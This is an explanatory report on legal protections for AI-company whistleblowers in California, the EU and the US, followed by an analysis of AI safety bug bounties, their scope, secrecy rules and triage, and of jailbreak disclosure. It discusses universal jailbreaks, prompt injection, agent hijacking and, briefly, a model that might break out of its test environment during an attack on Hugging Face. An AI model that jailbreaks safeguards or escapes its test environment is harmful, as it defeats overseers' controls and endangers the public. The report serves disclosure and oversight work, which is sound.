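Developers must tell covered employees about their rights. They can either post a permanent notice at work, with equivalent notices for new and remote staff, or send each employee a written notice every year and make sure the employee acknowledges it.

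An employee who suffers retaliation, such as dismissal, can sue. If the evidence shows that the report probably contributed to the dismissal, the employer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway for legitimate reasons. A judge can order temporary relief during the case, taking into account the chilling effect on colleagues, and can award lawyers' fees to an employee who wins. The state's penalty for retaliation is at most $10,000, compared with up to $1 million for breaking SB 53's other rules. Lawyers disagree about compensation. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticises the lack of compensatory and punitive damages, whereas the Institute for Law & AI expects a successful employee to recover damages.

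### When a broken promise becomes a breach of law

Employees outside the covered group can rely on section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, California's general whistleblower law. It protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of law to a government agency, or to someone inside the company with authority to deal with it. SB 53 made this older section much more useful by turning several safety promises into legal duties. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for staff at AI companies, explains that a large developer must now comply with its own published safety framework. Developers also may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

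This changes the position of the OpenAI engineer in the invented case, who discovered that a model due for release had not been given a biological-weapons test. If OpenAI's published framework required the test, skipping it would violate state law. The engineer could report directly to the Attorney General without having to be a covered employee or estimate how many people might die. Launch documents that misled the public about the test could be a separate violation.

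This route depends on what the company's framework requires, and a company can rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Before SB 53 took its final form, Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, warned that if the law protected staff only when a company broke its own policy, companies would have a reason to write weak policies. They preferred the approach of federal laws that protect government workers who report a substantial and specific danger, and railway workers who report a hazardous condition. SB 53 follows that approach for covered employees, with a much higher threshold, but the problem Bullock and Arnold described remains for everyone else.

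A protected report also doesn't guarantee a response. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has broken no law. A covered employee could lawfully warn the Attorney General about a reckless but legal training run, but the office might be able to do little more than pass the warning to the legislature, the governor or another agency.

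### Who lost protection in September 2025

Early drafts of SB 53 protected employees, contractors, board members and corporate officers. Amendments made between 2 and 5 September 2025 narrowed the group to employees in critical safety roles, according to the San Francisco Public Press. The Assembly committee's analysis lists the removal of contractors among the changes made to address opponents' concerns. The expert group that Newsom had convened recommended protecting contractors and third parties as well as employees. The Signals Network, a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers, and Oakland Privacy, a transparency group, backed an early draft but criticised the final one.

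Covered employees may report a danger before it causes harm, so the statute does not support the Public Press's further claim that most of the protection applies only after someone has suffered harm. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident do require actual harm, but that list mainly determines which employees are covered. The newspaper's description of thousands of junior staff as unprotected is also incomplete, because section 1102.5 still covers them when they report a violation of law.

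The criticism about contractors is much stronger, since section 1102.5 does not cover them either. AI companies often use contractors for red-teaming and safety evaluations, the very jobs in which someone might discover a dangerous capability. A contractor who works full-time for one company might persuade a court to treat them as an employee, but few would want to risk their livelihood on that argument.

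Sunny Gandhi of Encode, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, defended the narrower version. Gandhi told the Public Press that if too many people qualified, more of them might use the protections unfairly, and that companies worried about their trade secrets. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, called it balanced and stressed that it protects reports of unsafe practices that may not break the law.

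SB 53 protects reports to government and to certain people inside the company, but not disclosures to the press, which weakens Gandhi's argument. It also exempts covered employees' reports to the state from public-records requests. A contractor who told the Attorney General about a failed test would reveal nothing to a competitor unless the office leaked the information. Bullock and Arnold argue that a secure government hotline would reduce the risk to trade secrets, because officials would handle them under set procedures.

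New York may show whether broader protection leads to many unfair reports. Its general whistleblower law covers contractors and protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, with no minimum number of deaths. The state will rely on that law alongside its frontier AI statute, the RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027.

### The European AI Office and the Whistleblower Directive

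The European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, opened an online whistleblower tool in November 2025. Whistleblowers can write in any official EU language and remain anonymous while answering officials' questions through a secure inbox.

Legal protection comes from a separate law, the EU Whistleblower Directive of 2019, which requires member states to forbid retaliation against people who report breaches of certain EU laws. Article 87 of the AI Act adds breaches of the Act to that list. According to Kodama and Chen, employees with contracts under EU law could enforce this protection from August 2026. For more than eight months before that, people could use the tool, but the Directive protected them only if their report also involved a subject it already covered, such as product safety or data protection. In November 2025, the Commission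 proposed delaying parts of the AI Act, mainly the rules for high-risk systems.

The Directive protects a much wider group than SB 53 does, including self-employed contractors, subcontractors' staff, trainees, former workers, and relatives who might suffer retaliation at work. Reporters may go directly to an authority without first reporting to the company. National authorities should normally acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. The Directive also protects people who go public if an earlier report brought no appropriate action in time, or if they reasonably believe the public faces imminent danger.

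The EU Whistleblower Directive covers breaches of law, including conduct that appears to comply with a rule but defeats its purpose. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so launching one without proper tests is more likely to be a breach in Europe than in most of the United States. This brings the directive closer to a right to report any serious danger than its wording suggests.

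An engineer in San Francisco with a Californian contract can send a report to Brussels but can't assume that the Directive applies. The EU's code of practice may help a little. Companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, though Meta did not. The signatories promised not to retaliate against "any person" who gives authorities information about systemic risks learned through work for the company. That wording is broad enough to cover contractors and evaluators, but it is much less clear how a contractor in California could enforce the promise.

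### US federal law and the bills in Congress

The United States has no general federal whistleblower law for private companies. Congress has instead protected workers one subject at a time, and has not yet passed a statute for AI. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) uses OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face as an example. It is unclear whether federal law would have protected an employee who foresaw that a model might break out of its test environment and warned a government body.

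Some AI safety concerns also fall under securities law, for instance if a company misleads investors about its safety tests. Even then, protection depends on whom the employee tells. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), Paul Somers, a vice-president at a property company, had reported suspected securities violations to senior management but not to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The company dismissed him, and he sued under the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 financial reform law. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the act's protection against retaliation covers only people who have reported to the SEC.

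The older Sarbanes-Oxley Act does protect some internal reports, but the employee must file a complaint within 180 days and cannot claim the double back pay available under Dodd-Frank. The ruling creates a problem for companies that ask staff to come to them first, because an employee who does so and is dismissed before contacting the SEC loses Dodd-Frank's stronger protection.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would fill much of the gap. It would protect people who report a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security, whether they report it inside or outside the company, and it would stop employers from forcing retaliation disputes into private arbitration. Accounts differ on whether the bill covers independent contractors. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For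 Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) says it does, but Sayidali and colleagues describe contractor coverage as an improvement in a later version, which Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defence bill.

Grassley tried in late September to pass the original bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. The bill was still pending on 5 November. Sayidali and colleagues thought the defence bill gave the proposal its best chance of a vote.

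Congress could also take protection away, because SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) describes a draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026, which combined whistleblower protections with a three-year override of state laws on AI development. Trahan's office said the override would cover the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

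The three main frontier AI proposals in early December were Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. None of them would override stronger state laws, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. California's SB 53 already protects covered employees who report to a federal authority, so they could report to such a regulator, which would have the powers that the state's Attorney General lacks. Staff elsewhere would still need Congress to forbid retaliation.

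The table shows the protection available in December 2026. The EU column applies to people whose work falls under EU law.

| Reporter and disclosure | California | US federal law | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety employee warns an authority of a catastrophic danger that breaks no law | Yes, under SB 53 | No general protection | Promise by companies that signed the code of practice |
| Any other employee gives the same warning | No | No general protection | Promise by companies that signed the code of practice |
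| Any employee reports a breach of SB 53 or the EU AI Act to the authority responsible | Yes | No general protection, unless the facts also fall under another law, such as securities law | Yes, under the Directive |
| Contractor or evaluator reports such a breach | No, unless a court treats the person as an employee | No general protection, with the same exceptions | Yes, under the Directive |
| Employee tells a private evaluator without the company's permission | No | No general protection | No; an evaluator is not an authority |
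| Employee tells the press or the public | No explicit protection | No general protection | Only in limited cases, such as imminent danger |

### Why an evaluator is not a regulator

An evaluator may understand a safety concern better than a government office does. *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return*, by Ganz and Koch, cites a survey of frontier AI company staff by the AI Whistleblower Initiative, in which every respondent had little or no confidence that government would understand their concerns and act on them. Koch founded the initiative, and the article doesn't give the number of respondents, so the result is only a rough sign of opinion. Still, it helps explain why the 2024 letter called for reporting to an independent expert organisation as well as a regulator.

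The White House has given evaluators a larger role. AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, and one of its four commitments is to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", which means a company faces no legal penalty for ignoring it. The administration later gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire their auditors.

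OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers two days after it signed the accord. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been a point of contact for an evaluator investigating the Hugging Face attack, according to Koch. Another, Mikita Balesni, reported being told that the company had lost trust because of too many conversations with outside safety organisations. The three dispute OpenAI's charge that they mishandled sensitive information, and deny going beyond their jobs. Who is right depends on what OpenAI had authorised them to share, which the accord does not settle.

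The company's permission matters much less when an employee reports to a regulator. SB 53 and section 1102.5 name government bodies as recipients and forbid retaliation for reports that meet their conditions. Federal trade-secret law also gives immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. None of these provisions covers disclosures to a private evaluator, even one the company hired under an accord with the president. An employee who goes beyond the contacts or documents agreed for the evaluation may have broken a confidentiality agreement.

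The evaluator may then be unable to pass the information on. Ganz and Koch point out that lawmakers cut protection for evaluation organisations from SB 53 late in the process, and that a non-disclosure agreement can prevent them from going to a regulator or even to the company's board. If the company ignores the evaluator's findings, the evaluator may have to choose between staying silent and risking a lawsuit, and may also fear losing the client.

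Congress could narrow the difference. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, would let a Commerce Department official license independent organisations to assess AI companies, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). A licence could require assessors to report serious dangers, but employees would still need a law protecting their reports to those assessors. The SAFE AI Act would go further by placing government evaluators inside the companies, so employees could speak to a public authority at work.

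For now, an employee in California who thinks an evaluator has evidence of a violation takes less risk by telling the Attorney General where to find that evidence than by giving the evaluator more of it.

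## The case for company-run bug bounties with narrow scope

Whistleblower laws rarely protect independent researchers. AI companies usually offer them a bug bounty instead, and the company decides which flaws it will pay for. Most companies list only a few kinds of flaws, and several exclude jailbreaks. There are good reasons for some of these limits, although critics see them as a way to avoid bad news.

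### Dangerous flaws and unfixable ones

A universal jailbreak is dangerous to publish because people can copy it without understanding why it works. In 2026 a single jailbreak led the US government to impose export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The worry was that attackers could use Fable's advanced skill at exploiting security weaknesses, according to *Anthropic Cyber Jailbreak Bug Bounty & Severity Framework (Para Fable o "Mythos")* (El lado del mal, 2026). *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Anthropic brought the models back with a new classifier, a filter that blocks the jailbreak in over 99 per cent of cases. Such an episode gives a company reason to confine jailbreak research to vetted people who have agreed to confidentiality.

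This argument supports secrecy, but it doesn't justify refusing the reports. If a jailbreak is dangerous, the company should want to know about it, and a researcher with no private channel is more likely to post it online. Anthropic seems to agree, because one stated aim of its main jailbreak bounty is to give people a single legitimate place to report jailbreaks that are already public.

The better argument for refusing some reports is that nobody can fix the problems one at a time. An engineer can fix an ordinary bug by correcting the faulty line of code, but no single line makes a model give a rude or false answer. Google's rules state that fully preventing jailbreaks "may be completely infeasible" and that a jailbreak affects only the session of the user who attempts it. OpenAI used to exclude model safety issues from its bounty on the grounds that engineers could not fix them directly.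 A company that paid for every new wording that produced a rude answer would pay for the same problem thousands of times. Its own staff could learn more by measuring how often the model fails across a large set of prompts.

The Fable case shows a limit of this argument. Anthropic could not make its model impossible to jailbreak, but it could block one serious technique almost completely after learning of it. "No discrete fix" is therefore a good reason to exclude hallucinations (false statements that a model makes up) and bad manners, but not a technique that unlocks help with weapons or hacking.

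### What the companies pay for

OpenAI runs three bounties. Its security bounty covers conventional vulnerabilities and paid up to $20,000 when it opened in April 2023 (Fortune, 2023). In March 2026, OpenAI added a public Safety Bug Bounty for abuse and safety risks that are not security vulnerabilities (OpenAI, 2026). It pays up to $7,500, according to Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. In July, OpenAI made its biology bounty a continuing private programme, starting with GPT-5.6, and doubled the top reward to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026).

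Anthropic has two programmes for jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) describes the older one, which covers universal jailbreaks that extract detailed information about biological threats. The newer one, on the HackerOne portal, accepts jailbreaks that unlock Fable 5's hacking abilities. Anthropic launched it alongside a draft framework for grading such jailbreaks, and hopes companies and governments will use the framework to describe severity in the same terms.

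*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* summarises Google's rules for AI products. The essay, published on the Effective Altruism Forum in June 2026, criticises all three companies. Google's *Expanding Transparency* sets out the company's disclosure rules, which apply to its main bounty, the Google & Alphabet programme.

| Programme | Scope | Payment | Entry | Secrecy and disclosure |
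|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, security | Conventional vulnerabilities | Up to $20,000 at launch in 2023 | Public, through Bugcrowd | Researchers must use the Bugcrowd programme to discuss a vulnerability |
| OpenAI, safety | Agent hijacking that works at least half the time; other harmful agent actions; leaks of proprietary information; evasion of account controls. Jailbreaks excluded | Up to $7,500 | Public, through Bugcrowd | No non-disclosure agreement announced |
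| OpenAI, biology | Universal jailbreaks that defeat a set biosafety test | $50,000; less for partial success | Application with name, affiliation and experience | Non-disclosure agreement |
| Anthropic, model safety | New universal jailbreaks that answer a set of harmful biological questions | Up to $35,000 | Application | Non-disclosure agreement; no publication of any jailbreak without permission, even after a fix |
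| Anthropic, cyber jailbreaks | Jailbreaks of Fable 5 that unlock hacking help | Unclear | Through HackerOne | No non-disclosure agreement announced |
| Google, AI products | Harmful actions by AI systems, data leaks, model theft and similar. Jailbreaks and hallucinations excluded | Up to $20,000 | Public | Researchers may publish after reasonable notice; Google publishes some large rewards itself |

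Meta and Microsoft also accept reports of AI flaws. Meta excludes flaws that it cannot reproduce consistently, and pays less if, for instance, it deliberately lets anyone collect the exposed material. Microsoft has a separate severity table for AI and machine learning, which includes a category for inputs that make a model give the same highly unexpected output every time. Both companies therefore value reproducibility, as OpenAI does. It is unclear which AI flaws SpaceXAI accepts or what it pays for them.

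The AI-specific programmes with the highest rewards also have the strictest secrecy rules. The confidentiality agreement for the first version of OpenAI's current biology bounty covered "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications", according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026). Participants in Anthropic's programme may say publicly that they take part, but may not disclose what questions they were working on or how the safeguards operate. Anthropic also has discretion over how much to pay for each finding. Critics object both to these agreements and to companies assessing flaws in their own systems.

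Google shows that a bounty can have a narrow scope without much secrecy. It will automatically publish reports that reach its main programme on or after 1 December 2026 and earn $10,000 or more. It will wait at least 30 days after the fix and at least seven days after the reward before publishing. Researchers can suggest edits and have their names left off. Reports from special events that involve unreleased products are exempt. Most of Google's AI scope concerns hijacked agents and leaked data, so publishing a report after a fix is less risky than publishing a method for getting weapons advice.

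### What a precise target achieves

With a narrow bounty, researchers also know what counts as success. Before launching an early version of its classifiers, Anthropic gave outsiders ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harms. A jailbreak counted as universal only if it got detailed answers to all ten. The 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying. A vague invitation to report anything unsafe would have led to many arguments over what was unsafe and given Anthropic very little evidence about whether the classifiers worked.

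In February 2025, Anthropic followed this with a week-long open challenge. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that 339 researchers took part, with more than 300,000 chat interactions, and that four teams shared $55,000 for universal, nearly universal or multiple jailbreaks. Anthropic used the results to strengthen the classifiers. The target was as precise as in the private bounties, but participants did not have to be vetted. A company can therefore keep the scope narrow and still open a challenge to the public, at least when participants are attacking a demonstration with questions the company has chosen.

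Anthropic's top reward for a universal jailbreak has risen along with its models' abilities, from $15,000 in 2024 to $25,000 in 2025 and $35,000 now. It is hard to judge whether that is enough without knowing how long a successful attack takes, since someone who works for six weeks without finding one is not paid.

### How common narrow scope is

*Abuse risks are often inherent to product features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2026), a paper for the USENIX Security Symposium, examines how 264 AI vendors handle reports from outsiders. Piao, Li and Woods took the vendors from the product lists of Gartner, a market research firm. They found 168 policy documents by searching bounty portals, the companies' websites and a standard file in which websites publish security contacts.

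Only 48 of the vendors mentioned AI flaws. The researchers divided the relevant text from these vendors' policies into 422 passages and sorted them by theme. To check that the sorting did not depend on one person's judgement, two researchers independently classified the same 100 passages. Their agreement score was 0.816, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The research team also used archived pages to trace 205 changes to AI rules between 2018 and August 2025.

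About 40 per cent of the vendors ran a bug bounty, 16 per cent had a vulnerability disclosure policy without rewards, and 8 per cent offered only an email address or similar contact. The remaining 36 per cent had no public channel for reporting flaws, which is a more basic problem for researchers than narrow scope.

The next table shows how often policies explicitly accepted or excluded some of the main types of flaw. Prompt injection is the use of hostile text to change what a model does, and model extraction is the copying of a model or its workings.

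| Type of flaw | Accepted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 |
| Actions without authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

Companies almost always accept a report that shows someone crossing a security boundary, such as reading another customer's data, whether the attacker used a conventional bug or a cleverly worded prompt. They are much less consistent about reports of what a model said. The numbers are small, so a few policy changes could shift the balance between accepting and rejecting jailbreak reports.

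Companies that do accept reports of AI flaws don't usually pay less for them. Piao and colleagues found 33 bounties with public prices for AI flaws. Twenty paid the same as for other vulnerabilities, nine paid more than for most conventional flaws of similar severity, and four paid less.

To explain exclusions in their policies, eight vendors cited a lack of demonstrable impact, seven said the behaviour was to be expected from a model, and five mentioned poor reproducibility. Only two said that they could not patch the flaw, though this is the most principled argument for narrow scope.

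Piao and colleagues then compared the policies with 320 publicly reported incidents involving the vendors. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41 per cent of the incidents, yet only 5 per cent of vendors accepted reports about such problems. This probably overstates the mismatch, because the incident database relies on journalists and volunteers, who notice an offensive chatbot more easily than a data leak that a company fixed quietly. The researchers recommend separate channels that would at least let companies track content failures, but do not ask companies to pay for reports of them.

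A company may still fix AI flaws when its policy doesn't mention AI, as the coding tool Cursor did with a prompt injection flaw. OpenAI's position has also changed since the study's cut-off. In 2025 it was among eight vendors that sent AI issues to a separate channel with no reward, and seven months later it opened the Safety Bug Bounty. Scope may be narrow partly because a company is at an early stage, with staff to check software bugs but nobody whose job is to reproduce a model's bad behaviour.

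### The criticism of OpenAI's payouts

The June 2026 essay argues that the new bounties are still too modest. It notes that OpenAI had rewarded only six vulnerabilities, and that the average payout over the previous three months was $250, the minimum reward.

These figures cover only the Safety Bug Bounty. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns* reports that OpenAI's security bounty had rewarded 409 vulnerabilities by the time the safety programme opened. A few days later, DIGIT reported that the security programme's average payout over three months was $590.95, which is also modest, although the programme is busy and has a long record.

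OpenAI opened the safety programme to the public only on 25 March 2026, although the essay dates it to July 2025. DIGIT counted two rewards within days of the opening. Most of the six rewards may therefore date from the first three months or so of public operation. Six rewards are too few to show whether OpenAI pays fairly. The essay says the most likely explanation for the small number is that OpenAI's systems were already fairly robust, but it also suggests that few people knew about the bounty or that OpenAI defined valid reports narrowly to save money. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right, because OpenAI doesn't publish the reports it accepted and rejected or its reasons.

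The essay also objects to the requirement that a flaw be reproducible at least half the time, because a terrorist group seeking help with a weapon would need a jailbreak to work only once. The example is sound, but OpenAI set the 50 per cent threshold for hijacked agents, and jailbreaks that give help with biological weapons belong in the biology bounty. According to the essay, the safety programme's detailed rules also allow for less reliable attacks if the result is serious enough and the researcher shows that it was not a fluke.

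Some reliability threshold is reasonable, since analysts would otherwise have to rerun unreliable attacks dozens of times. But the company could ask the researcher to do the reruns and submit a record of every attempt, including failures. It could also lower the threshold for attacks that could cause more harm.

Some of the essay's other proposals would cost little. Companies could publish examples of accepted and rejected reports, with details removed where necessary, so that researchers waste less time on flaws that don't qualify. Companies could also mention the bounty in the chatbot itself. People without credentials could try their ideas in a test environment under a non-disclosure agreement, and a language model could grade the attempts. The essay also recommends that companies study whether their safety bounties help, since the effect may be negligible.

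### A thousand reports

The problem with the essay's preference for public submissions is volume. If a bounty receives 1,000 reports and an engineer takes 30 minutes to check each one, the checking takes 500 hours. If 2 per cent of the reports are valid, the company has found 20 real flaws and spent 25 hours of an engineer's time on each, before anyone starts to fix them.

Elastic, a software company with a bounty on HackerOne, says that a senior security engineer spends 30 to 60 minutes on a typical report, so the example's 30 minutes is at the low end. At an hour each, the review time per valid report in the example rises to 50 hours. A wider scope could increase it further. If accepting all harmful answers brought in another 1,000 reports, of which five were valid, each extra flaw would take 100 hours of review even at 30 minutes per report. Writing a plausible report now takes a language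 model only a minute or two.

Lee (2026), in *Navigating the AI Wave*, dates the start of HackerOne's AI-driven increase in reports to February 2026. By the third quarter, HackerOne was receiving 130 per cent more reports than a year earlier. Submissions to Bugcrowd more than quadrupled during three weeks in March, and most were false positives or poor AI-generated findings, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*. Google receives 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023, and the average report is three times as long.

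The developers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, were the first to close their bounty, at the end of January 2026, and they stopped rewarding reports altogether. TechRadar's *Google benches open source bug bounty program* also quotes Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux development, complaining in May that AI reports had made the Linux security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable". Many people were finding the same bugs with the same tools, and maintainers spent their time telling them that others had already found those bugs.

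In March, Google began to demand stronger proof for certain tiers of its open-source bounty (CSO Online, *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google*, 2026). On 1 October it stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities in that bounty, which covers projects such as the Go programming language. Google explained that the "vast majority" of automated submissions were invalid (Markovic, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*, 2026). It still accepts reports about the open-source supply chain, is still processing earlier submissions and directs researchers to its other bounties. It has promised an update in the first quarter of 2027.

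Intel's case is less clear. In September 2026 it suspended a bounty that had paid between $500 and $100,000, and opened a programme on the Intigriti portal that accepts reports but pays nothing. Phoronix guessed in *Intel Appears To End Its Bug Bounty Program* that AI reports played a part, but Intel gave no reason. The decision may hurt Intel, which said that 105 of the 231 vulnerabilities it addressed in 2020 had come through the bounty, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel suspends bug bounty program that paid up to $100,000 per flaw*.

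All of this evidence comes from bounties for conventional software. No AI company has published how many reports its safety bounty receives or what share are valid. But these bounties probably attract many false reports too, since OpenAI and Anthropic use the same portals. Someone can use a language model to fabricate a report about a misbehaving agent as easily as one about a memory error, and the report about the agent may take longer to disprove.

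There are also more real flaws to find. In Help Net Security's *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO* (2026), Kara Sprague says that valid reports of AI vulnerabilities rose by 222 per cent, while the number of programmes with AI systems in scope doubled in two years. Total payouts to researchers in the first half of 2026 were 26 per cent higher than a year earlier. HackerOne makes its money from bounties, so Sprague has an interest in reporting growth, but payouts are harder to inflate than submissions. If these figures are right, a company that closes its bounty because of the noise will miss a growing number of real flaws.

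### What the filters cost newcomers and anonymous reporters

Most companies have kept their bounties open and tried to reduce the number of bad reports. Their methods affect people differently depending on whether they have a track record and whether they are willing to identify themselves.

| Remedy | Cost to an anonymous reporter | Cost to a first-time reporter |
|---|---|---|
| Identity check before submission | Exclusion from the paid programme | A single check |
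| Minimum reputation | Must keep one username and build up a record | A few trial reports, or none |
| Limit on open reports | Little, if the person has only one flaw to report | Delay if early reports wait in the queue |
| Lower pay for the public | Little, if the person doesn't want money | Less for the same finding |
| Working proof | No need for a name, though the proof may hold clues | Time and technical skill |
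| Automated triage | No need for a name | Risk that software dismisses an unusual report |
| No rewards | No need to give payment details | Unpaid work |

Identity checks do the most damage to anonymity. Portals have long had to identify people before paying them, but they now do so before accepting a report to a paid programme. Bugcrowd introduced this requirement in May 2026 for the bounties it manages. Researchers must take a live selfie and upload a passport or other government document, according to Bugcrowd's *Verifying Your Identity*. HackerOne followed between July and September, and Intigriti calls the change industry-wide. Researchers willing to give up the reward must still show identification to use the paid route.

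The portals have a reasonable motive for checking passports. Bugcrowd found that people it had banned came back under new names, that some used several accounts to spread their submissions, and that some were using its feedback to train AI systems. A passport check makes this much harder. Bugcrowd and HackerOne also leave their unpaid disclosure programmes open to people who haven't passed one, so an anonymous reporter can still submit a report if the company runs such a programme.

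Anthropic's recent change shows how easily that option can disappear. In May 2026, Anthropic closed its unpaid vulnerability disclosure programme on HackerOne to new submissions and sent researchers to its paid bounty. Within a few months, Cyber Security News' *HackerOne Requires ID Verification for Bug Bounty Program Submissions* reported that anyone submitting to a bounty on the portal had to verify their identity first, while unpaid public programmes were exempt. Anthropic also offers a direct submission form, but it is unclear whether people can use it without verifying their identity.

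Reputation limits are harder on newcomers. HackerOne calculates a score called Signal from the quality of a researcher's past reports. Under rules that took effect on 27 July 2026, GitHub (2026) allows people below its threshold up to four initial submissions, which should be enough for someone with one real finding. Node.js' *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports* describes a stricter rule, under which new researchers cannot report through HackerOne and must contact the project's security team on Slack. Both rules also discourage people from using a new pseudonym for each sensitive report, because every new name starts without a score.

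GitHub sets a threshold for joining its invitation-only bug bounty programme, which pays more than its public one. A critical vulnerability earns $10,000 in the public programme and at least $30,000 in the private one. For less severe flaws, the public programme pays about a quarter of the private rate. Newcomers can qualify for the private programme with one critical finding, two high, four medium or seven low ones. This rewards good work and keeps the private programme open to new researchers, but a newcomer whose first finding is critical earns at most a third of what an established researcher would get for it.

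Limits on the number of reports are less restrictive if the company sets them sensibly. Apple limits how many reports each researcher can have open, and those who reach the limit reportedly must wait 30 days unless they obtain extra capacity. *Apple Caps Open Bug-Bounty Reports After Surge in Unvalidated AI Findings* (Ticong, 2026) notes that Apple has not disclosed the limit. Bugcrowd throttles only accounts with poor results and bans those that submit ten or more invalid reports. Neither company's rules should much affect someone who has found one dangerous flaw.

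Requiring proof is fairer in principle, because the program judges each report regardless of who sent it. GitHub requires a working demonstration of the attack and its consequences. Google asked for either a successful reproduction in its automated testing system or a correction that the project's maintainers had already accepted, according to Briefly's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google*. An accepted correction is workable proof for open-source code but not for a closed AI model, which outsiders can't correct. Proof is also awkward when the flaw is that a model gives dangerous biological advice, since the demonstration is itself dangerous. OpenAI and Anthropic avoid some of this difficulty by giving participants fixed questions, but participants must first apply and sign an agreement.

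Requiring proof may not be enough either. Google still had to pause part of its open-source bounty about six months after it raised its standard of proof. The new requirement covered only some tiers, so this is not a fair test of a universal rule, but it suggests that people with automated tools will keep submitting reports even when most of them fail.

Automated triage could reduce the cost of checking reports without requiring reporters to prove their identity. Lee says that HackerOne's AI agents now handle close to half of all reports, mainly spam, duplicates and other clear cases, at least as accurately as human analysts. In *Agents vs. agents*, Kakavas describes a system at Elastic that costs $2 a report and matches human decisions 85 per cent of the time.

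Such a system would cost $2,000 to screen the invented bounty's 1,000 reports. Suppose it makes the wrong decision on 15 per cent of both valid and invalid reports. It would pass 17 of the 20 valid reports to engineers, along with 147 invalid ones, and reject the other three valid reports. Engineers would need 82 hours to check the 164 reports, or less than five hours for each valid flaw, compared with 25 before. The actual error rate might be lower, or might differ between valid and invalid reports. Human analysts make mistakes too, so agreement with them is only a rough measure of accuracy.

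The three lost reports would probably not be a random sample, because an automated system learns from past decisions and a strange new failure in an AI agent may not resemble anything in its records. HackerOne reduces the risk by sending a closed report to a person if the researcher comments on it, but someone who created an account for a single warning may never log in again. A company that cares about rare AI failures should therefore also have people review a random sample of the reports the software closes.

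## The case for shared and open disclosure of AI flaws

Even a well-run bug bounty sends each report to one company, which then decides how serious the flaw is, when to fix it and, in many cases, whether the researcher may tell anyone else. Supporters of shared disclosure want an independent organisation to make some of these decisions, as CERT/CC has long done for conventional software.

One reason for shared disclosure is that a flaw in one model may also exist in others, and a developer that fixes its own model may have little wish to help a competitor fix the same problem. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026), by Rich Barton-Cooper and Adam Gleave, cites research by one of them that combined simple, publicly known techniques and found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models. Barton-Cooper manages research at MATS, an AI safety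 nonprofit, and Gleave heads FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for companies and governments.

Companies also judge reports of flaws in their own models. They like to advertise that their models have withstood outside testing, so confirming a universal jailbreak is embarrassing. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, even FAR.AI, which has contacts at most of the large developers, finds that these companies dispute its severity ratings, set their own timetables for fixes and don't promise to act.

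The disagreement over Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026 showed what can happen when no neutral party grades a flaw's severity. Anthropic called the problem a potential, narrow jailbreak for which it had only verbal evidence, while the Trump administration cited a report from a highly credible partner. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), recounts that the Commerce Department restricted the model while the problem's severity was still in dispute.

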